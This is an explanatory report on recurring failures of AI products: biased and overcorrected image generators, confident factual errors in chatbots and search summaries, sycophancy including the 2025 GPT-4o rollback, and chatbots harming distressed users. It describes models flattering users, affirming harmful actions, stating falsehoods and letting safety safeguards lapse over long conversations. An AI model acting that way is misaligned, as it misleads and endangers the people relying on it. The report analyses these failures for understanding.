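Raghavan said Google built Gemini's image feature with the bias of earlier image generators in mind, so the company had clearly learned from them. But it applied the lesson too widely, to requests where showing a range of people made no sense.

But by then there was also some public evidence of the remedy's side effects. Four months before Gemini's launch, OpenAI had warned in the DALL·E 3 system card that rewriting a prompt could change its meaning. Its early versions had rewritten prompts too heavily, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to nonhuman things. None of those examples concerned history, so a Google engineer would have had to make the connection to historical images. One Adobe customer had described a problem closer to Gemini's. Albergotti found that in May 2023, nine months before Gemini's pause, the customer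 complained that Firefly "insists" on a diverse mix when asked for an elderly white man. But a rival could easily miss a customer complaint.

Google should have been able to find the problem on its own. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). The test would have required only a list of historical and specific prompts and someone to look at the pictures. OpenAI's published evaluations for DALL·E 3 checked whether its software rewrote the prompts that it should, but a developer also needs to check that the software leaves other prompts unchanged.

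Some critics blamed Google's politics instead. The analyst Ben Thompson argued that an extreme left-wing culture at the company had shaped the product. Adobe has a more traditional corporate culture, according to Albergotti, and trained Firefly on stock, openly licensed and public domain images, yet Firefly produced the same kinds of pictures. This suggests that a shared remedy matters more than one company's culture, though politics may still have influenced Google's choices. Albergotti thought the flaw was inherent in the technology. The results from Wan and colleagues suggest that he was too pessimistic, since adding the relevant facts recovered the lost accuracy.

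Under the definition used here, Meta and Adobe did not repeat Google's failure, because their image generators were already on the market when Google paused its own. All three tools failed because their developers, trying to avoid the same stereotypes, corrected for them without adequate exceptions. Meta and Adobe can still fairly be criticized for leaving the problem in place after Google's failure made it widely known.

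### Bias in current image generators

Image generators still show strong racial and gender skews, though the direction now depends on the developer and the wording of the prompt. In early 2026, Balestrio tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and generated 1,600 images from each model. Google's model generated women 93.7% of the time. OpenAI's generated men 70.6% of the time overall, but "a human being" produced 99.2% men and "someone" produced 72.5% women.

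A face classifier labelled more than 96% of all the people in the images as white, and none of those in the Google images as Black. The 96% figure may understate the variety, because separate measurements found a fair number of medium skin tones in the Google images, although make-up and lighting could explain part of that. Still, Google's model showed very little variety in images that left room for it, two years after the company apologized for showing a range of people where it shouldn't have. Balestrio used the companies' programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently if they add their own instructions.

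Image generators also still reproduce occupational stereotypes. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. For professions with no strong stereotype, men appeared in 68.3% of images, which suggests that the models default to men.

Newer image generators are not reliably less biased. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That newest model generated more women in traditionally female jobs, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 did somewhat better on the five most stereotyped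 occupations, with 68.5% men compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models, though its figure is based on only 20 images per occupation.

The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Gupta and Brown found that women appeared in about 22% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of social workers, compared with 82% of the real workforce. Bloomberg had found that Stable Diffusion overrepresented women among social workers. Differences in prompts and labelling may each explain some of the disagreement. Bloomberg's reporters judged gender by eye, while Gupta and Brown used the face classifier DeepFace, which might mistake some women for men. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the classifier on 48, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the overall skew, though they could still distort the result for a single occupation.

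In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected human ratings of images from five generators, including Midjourney and DALL·E 3, and found that established bias metrics only partly matched those ratings. All of these audits used still images, so they do not show how far video generators share the problem.

The disagreement is partly about what an unbiased generator would draw. Gupta and Brown compared their images with an even split between men and women and with the US workforce, while OpenAI weighted its additions to DALL·E 2 prompts by the world's population. These targets conflict. For example, women are 16% of American engineers, so a model that matched the workforce would draw about five male engineers for every woman and fail a test of equal numbers. OpenAI conceded in the DALL·E 3 system card that its choice might not match the make-up of any particular culture or region.

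## Confident factual errors in launch demos and search answers

The failures in this section are factual errors, whereas people can reasonably disagree about what an unbiased image generator should draw. In a February 2023 advertisement, Google's chatbot Bard misidentified the telescope that first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Less than three months earlier, Meta had withdrawn a science model that generated false information. In the same week as Bard's error, Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot that misreported a company's finances. False AI-generated statements later appeared at the top of Google's search results and in news alerts on Apple's iPhones.

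### Why models state falsehoods fluently

A language model learns in pretraining to continue text plausibly. After the words "she was born on", it will usually supply a date, whether or not its training data included that woman's birthday. A wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes such errors as classification failures, since a model that cannot tell false statements from true ones will sometimes generate false ones.

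Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If the benchmark instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the leading benchmarks are scored, since adding more hallucination tests would leave the old incentive in place.

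Human feedback can also encourage confident errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so RLHF can reward a plausible fabrication over an admission of ignorance. Developers train and grade their models in broadly similar ways, so they share this cause of error, and a company that knows about a rival's false answers can still produce its own.

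How far training can fix this is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model will hallucinate on at least some possible inputs, and evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their own answers are right. The proof doesn't establish how often ordinary users will see an error, and the evidence suggests that developers could at least train models to express more of the uncertainty they can already estimate.

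### What changes when the model can search

A search-based product looks up pages related to the question and puts passages from them into the model's input. The model writes an answer based on those passages, and the product adds links. This helps with recent or obscure facts, but the answer can now also be wrong because the page is unreliable or the model misunderstands it.

Google's advice to eat rocks came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, which a geological software company had republished on its website. In May 2024, people began asking Google "How many rocks should I eat?" According to *AI Overviews*, Google's post explaining that month's errors, practically nobody had asked this before, and there was hardly any serious writing about it. The search system therefore found the software company's copy, one of the only pages that addressed the question, and the language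 model summarised the joke as advice. One answer quoted by Fortune (2024) began, "Eating the right rocks can be good for you because they contain minerals." Google displayed the summary above its ordinary results, with a link to the page.

The model's source recommended eating rocks, so a check that compared the answer with that source would have passed it.

Other errors come from misreading a good source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives an example from Google's Gemini, which wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page Gemini cited described the tariffs as punishment for not doing enough about fentanyl trafficking.

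A model can also merge sources from different dates, or treat an old source as current. In a single answer to a Dutch broadcaster, Microsoft's Copilot identified Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death as 21 April 2025. In an answer to the BBC, it described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on an article from 2006.

### Galactica, Bard and the Bing demo

On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia-style articles. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-looking nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. It also invented citations, which chatbots now do less often. Meta withdrew the demo after three days but left the model available to researchers.

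Galactica's own website warned that language models can hallucinate, so Meta knew about the problem. If a few scientists had requested articles in their own fields, and some on things that don't exist, they would have shown how convincing the nonsense looked. But they could not have checked every article the public might request, so Meta had to decide whether to offer everyone a tool that it knew made things up.

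Google's Bard advertisement, posted on 6 February 2023, was much easier to check because it showed only one answer. Asked about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that a nine-year-old might like, Bard said the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had already taken one in 2004 with the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope. Bard may have garbled NASA's announcement, made a few months before the advertisement, of Webb's own first picture of such a planet. Anyone who looked up the claim could have caught the mistake. After Reuters reported it on 8 February, Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing and that it was starting a programme of outside testers.

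Microsoft demonstrated its Bing chatbot on 7 February. When asked to summarise the clothing company Gap's quarterly results, Bing gave an operating margin of 5.9%, but the figure in Gap's report was 4.6%. The engineer Dmitri Brereton published this and other errors about a week later. Bing had the report to work from, so the demo was early public evidence that giving a model the right document doesn't guarantee the right answer. Checking the figures against the report would have revealed the problem in minutes. Microsoft soon said it planned to send the model four times as much source material for questions such as those about numbers in financial reports.

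Bard's mistake became news the day after the Bing demo, so Microsoft had no chance to learn from it. But both companies had Galactica as a warning, and OpenAI had said when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Google and Microsoft were in a hurry to respond to ChatGPT, but they had chosen the questions and seen the answers before making them public. They could have caught these errors through ordinary fact-checking, without any progress in AI.

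### AI Overviews and Apple's news summaries

The Bing demo had been public for 15 months when Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024. There was no equally famous precedent for the narrower problem of mistaking satire for fact, but Google's engineers hardly needed a competitor's example to know that the web contains satire.

Google said it had tested the feature extensively before launch, with adversarial testing, samples of typical queries and trials on a share of real searches. A sample of typical queries would almost certainly have missed the question about rocks. The glue answer is harder to excuse, because it offered a Reddit joke as the remedy for an ordinary problem, cheese sliding off pizza. Testers who asked everyday cooking questions and read the answers might well have caught a similar error. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reported an error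 unrelated to food, an answer that only 17 American presidents had been white.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, restricted forum posts in answers where they could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. But 9to5Google later found AI Overviews recommending glue again, this time drawing on news articles about the original mistake, which the restriction on forum posts didn't cover.

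Google said some of the most alarming screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking while pregnant. It also reported that overviews violated its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries where they appeared. That figure is not a good measure of accuracy, because the policies cover harmful or obscene material, and an answer can be false without being either.

Apple's iPhone software introduced errors when it condensed notifications from reliable sources into short summaries, with no web search involved. In December 2024, one summary under the BBC's logo falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested", as Willison (2024) noted. A third named the winner of a darts final before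 the match, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

Willison understood that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries. Small models are generally less capable, which may have contributed to the errors, but Bing's much larger model had also misstated a document it had been given, so Apple had fair warning of the general problem. Apple could have run the feature on a few weeks of real headlines and had someone compare the summaries with the stories.

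In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI-generated summaries for news and entertainment apps. Summaries from other apps would appear in italics, with a warning that they might contain mistakes (The Decoder, *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*). Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*), a standard that no language model developer could currently promise to meet.

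### How often assistants and search answers are wrong

A developer can check every answer in an advertisement, but not the answers to billions of queries. For those, it can only reduce the rate of errors and choose which questions to answer.

The EBU and the BBC tried to measure the error rate of AI assistants on news questions. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of four assistants. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. They graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any editorial slant the assistant added. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%.

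| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers, which is consistent with a common cause. Sourcing varied much more, so Gemini's poor sourcing probably had a cause Google could have fixed. In one case, Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk using a satirical Radio France segment as evidence. Google had limited satire in AI Overviews a year earlier, but evidently had not fully applied that lesson to its own chatbot.

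The study has limitations. The graders worked for news organizations that want more control over how AI companies use their work, and asking for one broadcaster's material may have made sourcing harder. Encouragingly, the share of BBC-graded answers with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's first round, which used answers from December 2024 and paid versions of some assistants. But the assistants now rarely avoided errors by declining to answer. They refused 0.5% of questions across the whole study, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

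Newer tests of AI Overviews also show higher accuracy, but many correct answers include claims that their cited sources don't fully support. The AI company Oumi tested the overviews for the *New York Times* on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Search Engine Land reported that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. But Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reported that only 39% of the newer overviews were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. On the 158 questions where Oumi could compare the two versions, the share of answers that were correct but included an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

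Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi also compared the answers only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it may have counted some claims as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into individual claims and read the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. Most of these unsupported claims did not appear in any cited page, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a source. For example, one overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would only loop around the Moon.

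The true rate of unsupported claims could be as low as about 5.3%, because the researchers could not read the social media pages that some overviews cited. They also measured whether the cited sources supported a claim, not whether it was true, so the advice to eat rocks would have counted as supported. Better sources may not help much, since Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources had little to do with how faithfully it reported them.

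Even a low error rate produces many errors at Google's scale. Search Engine Land estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by applying the 9% error rate Oumi found to Google's 5 trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because most searches don't produce an overview. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, as in the sample from Xu and colleagues, the figure would be about 7 million an hour, and probably fewer if typical questions are easier than SimpleQA's. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

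Accuracy also depends heavily on the product and the subject. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that when NPR and NewsGuard tested false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than ordinary search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots were less reliable about voting before the American midterm elections in November 2026. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) described a study of seven AI products for a nonprofit, in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT about one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. But if the real gap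 is close to that size, much of the error rate on such questions is not inherent to language models, and the worse performers could reduce it.

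## Flattering models before and after the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. This is the best-known case of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise. Researchers at Anthropic, a direct competitor, had described the behaviour in 2022 and found part of its cause in 2023. OpenAI was therefore partly repeating a known failure, although the earlier warning came from research and not from a public embarrassment.

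### The warning in Anthropic's research

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested seven sizes of the company's language model at six stages of RLHF. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), they began each question with a made-up biography in which the user stated a view on a subject such as politics or philosophy, then measured how likely the model was to choose each answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred.

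A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, which echoed users' opinions, changed factual answers to suit them and copied their mistakes. They also examined records of human raters' choices and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

OpenAI had about 18 months to act on this before its April 2025 update, and it knew about the problem. It later said that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI also explicitly discouraged sycophancy in the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave.

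### How RLHF turns a slight preference into a habit

The human ratings in RLHF are often choices between two answers. Engineers use them to train a reward model, which predicts people's choices and scores the chat model's answers during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias in those choices can grow during this process.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. Raters are almost evenly split, but they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The usual kind of reward model turns that preference into a difference in score, equal to the logarithm of the odds:

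ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Agreeing therefore scores 0.20 higher than correcting. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by e^(0.20β), where β is how strongly training favours high scores over keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

If the original model agreed with the mistaken user 30% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to 34%. Heavier training raises it to 54% with β = 5 and 76% with β = 10, even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement. The effect is much weaker when the original model rarely agreed. Starting from 1%, even β = 10 raises agreement only to 7%.

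Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a mistaken opinion from the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the rest. RLHF can therefore also reduce sycophancy if raters prefer answers that correct the user's mistakes.

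In theory, the developer can correct this by subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the bias exactly. But the developer needs software that reliably detects agreement, and agreement is hard to detect when an answer supports the user through its framing or by leaving out an objection.

RLHF is also only part of the explanation. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 versions of 30 open models saved at different points in training. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model switched sides. Most of the models already gave way to users before RLHF or any other post-training.

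In one model, OLMo-3 7B, a contrary opinion from the user initially made the model 24 percentage points more likely to switch its answer. The effect rose to 59 points soon after engineers added instruction data late in pretraining. Post-training then increased the tendency to switch in some models and reduced it in others. A developer that looks for the cause only in its human ratings may therefore miss part of it.

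### The April 2025 update

OpenAI wanted the update to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

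A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores correcting a user 0.2 points higher than agreeing, and the thumbs signal scores agreeing 0.4 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, correcting scores 0.08 points higher overall. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, agreeing scores 0.04 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

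The thumbs signal may also have been more biased than ordinary ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, since people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. They did not test this, but the person who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is normally the one who wrote the prompt.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also not made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the release process. Hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, as some of the experts among them were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

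OpenAI decided to launch anyway based on an A/B test that measured whether people liked the model. This is a poor way to detect flattery because people often enjoy it. OpenAI later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

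OpenAI therefore knew of Anthropic's lesson. It had a written rule against sycophancy and its staff were discussing the risk, but it had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release.

### Sycophancy in rival models

Flattery was also common in other companies' models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The tests used 3,027 requests for personal advice, which came with answers from Reddit users or professional columnists, and 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, such as lying about having sent some documents. Another AI model judged whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

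The study's main finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", where 49% is a gap in percentage points. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives results for each model. On the requests for advice, the human answers affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models 77–94%, or about 87% on average. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as the humans did, a gap of about 48 points. The table shows five of the models.

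| Source of the answer | Affirmed the user when asked for advice | Affirmed harmful or irresponsible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39% | no figure |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% |

These percentages exclude most answers because the researchers counted only those that clearly approved or disapproved. Across all answers to the requests for advice, humans explicitly affirmed the user 12% of the time, GPT-4o 19% and GPT-5 39%. Both models were still more approving than humans, but the gap for GPT-4o is much smaller than in the headline percentages.

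A third test avoided this problem by requiring a verdict. The researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and the forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The GPT-4o version in this study came out five months before the flattering update, so OpenAI's rollback could not have restored a model free of sycophancy. Every model except GPT-5 was released before the rollback, so OpenAI's rivals could not have learned from it when building theirs. Their similar results on advice are consistent with a common cause, but the large differences on harmful actions suggest that a developer's own choices also matter.

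### Sycophancy after the rollback

Parikh (2026) notes in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy. GPT-5 still affirmed users who asked for advice about as often as the older GPT-4o did.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, examined whether sycophancy has changed over time across the industry. They sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 opening messages, in which a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Another model counted the arguments in each reply. All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but since 2024 one-sidedness has risen only slightly, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

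Parikh found what looks like a big improvement. He asked models about everyday choices, such as naming a cat, and required a yes or no. Some questions were neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?") and others invited agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The first version of his study covered 45 models, and the October 2026 version covers 106. In five of six model families, the oldest models said yes to the leading questions about as often as to the neutral ones, or more often, but the newest said yes to the leading questions less often.

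| Family | Older model | Effect of "right?" (percentage points) | Newer model | Effect of "right?" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4 | GPT-6.1 Sol | −28 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku | +7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −39 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −9 |
| Grok | Grok 4.20 | +5 | Grok 4.7 | −3 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5 72B | +16 | Qwen 3.8 2.4T | −5 |
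| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | +4 |

Several of these effects, including both of Grok's, are too small to distinguish from chance. Across the model families, though, newer models resisted "right?" more than older ones.

The resistance depends heavily on the wording, though. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Models also agreed much more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with a confident "right?". When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, both old and new models resisted "right?", and the trend disappeared.

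A model that had really stopped flattering users would respond the same way to all these phrasings. Parikh suggests that if developers trained their models on requests with tags like "right?", a test that uses the same tag would make the problem look fixed when it isn't. He doesn't know how the developers trained them, so this is a guess.

Progress can also reverse within one company. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, slightly above where it started.

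### Do users want to be flattered?

If people prefer sycophantic models, developers have a commercial reason to keep making them. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour either as justified or as unacceptable. People who got the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

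This experiment shows that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong. Neither version was balanced, so it doesn't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. For each decision, the researchers randomly gave the person no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or the same kind of chatbot with an added instruction to make people feel confident in the choice they were already leaning towards, so the same person could use both versions. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful than the ordinary one by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and less enjoyable by 0.03 points. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for this last difference is weak.

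Both results could be right if people like some validation but no more than ordinary models already give. In that case, a developer might lose users by making its model much more critical but would gain nothing by making it more flattering. Users in OpenAI's A/B test did like the more flattering GPT-4o, but they may have liked other changes in the same update. People may also want more validation in a casual chat than in advice about investing.

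Sycophantic advice can still be useful. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, yet on average moved their decisions away from those leanings. It also made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. The researchers think it did so by raising points that people overlooked. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on how far people followed their leanings. Most of the decisions were impersonal, however, and the researchers accept that flattery may do more harm when someone's identity or pride is at stake, as in a quarrel.

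### Why the measurements conflict

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 affirmed 91% of users who asked for advice, counting only clear answers. But it accepted the user's answer only 4% of the time in *PARROT* (2025), a test in which the user asserts a wrong answer to a question. The tests measure different behaviours, since a model can reject a wrong answer and still tell someone they were right to ignore their sister's calls.

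*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers to sort out the meanings of sycophancy. It separates agreement with what users believe from affirmation of users themselves, such as praise for their abilities or approval of their feelings. Both can be open or subtle, and a model that leaves out a counterargument is an example of the subtle kind. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with factual mistakes, but only one covered subtle flattery of a person's abilities or character. In a survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count.

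Rankings of developers depend on the test. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its answer when the user objects, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests how much a model validates people who ask for personal advice.

Newer Gemini models have shown the opposite pattern. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of five models when the user simply stated a wrong answer. Its reasoning gave way 31% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which tested models on personal and workplace conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most validating of ten models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least validating. These are different versions of Gemini, so part of the change may come from the models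 themselves.

Greater ability doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy either. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct engineering homework from a student who insisted that it was wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed the correct work only 56.5% of the time. A model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted whether it would stand by a correct solution.

Fixing one kind of sycophancy may also leave the others in place. Ye and colleagues cite research showing that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can change one without changing the other. They also cite a finding that training models to be warm makes them substantially more sycophantic, so a developer that only wants a friendlier chatbot may bring the problem back.

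In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, one-sided arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on people's decisions better than flattery did. A rival that drew the obvious lesson from the GPT-4o episode and tested only for gushing praise before a launch could miss the more influential behaviour.

A developer also cannot simply copy a rival's list of questions on which the rival's model gives way. Huang and Cai compared models that different teams had built from the same base, and found that they gave way on different questions. Using an earlier version of Tülu-3 8B from its own post-training to predict where it would give way removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling model removed only 19%. Developers can share methods for testing sycophancy, but each has to find the questions on which its own model gives way.

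## Harm to minors and vulnerable users of chatbots

Some people who confide in chatbots are children or are in serious distress, and an over-agreeable model can be dangerous for them. Since 2023, several families have linked a relative's suicide to conversations with a chatbot, first on companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, and later on ChatGPT. Courts have decided very little about these claims. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a court-record review published by the app maker Veisund, Moen (2026) found that as of 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

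These failures are also harder to notice than a racist post or a false search answer. They develop over weeks in private conversations, so no outsider sees and shares them, and the developer may not know that the user is a minor.

### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help. But it acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards work best in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates them many messages later. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. This probably has the same cause as Sydney's drift, except that the conversation is filled with despair and sympathetic replies instead of provocation.

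Heavy use is risky even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a safeguard works on 99% of the messages that need it, and its failures are independent. Someone who sends 300 such messages has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one bad answer. At 99.9% reliability, the chance is still 26%. A model can therefore do well on a test of single questions and still give bad answers to many of its heaviest users.

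*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how ChatGPT behaves over 20-turn conversations. Another model played a user with a conspiracy theory, signs of psychosis or mania, or a pseudoscientific idea, and two research assistants graded each reply. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. Both models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn, which fits OpenAI's account of safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on.

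The study used only 14 scenarios for each model and setting, and the simulated users were not specifically minors. Such tests can also easily mislead. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the app than through the programming interface researchers normally use. When the researchers repeated a test through that interface two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed.

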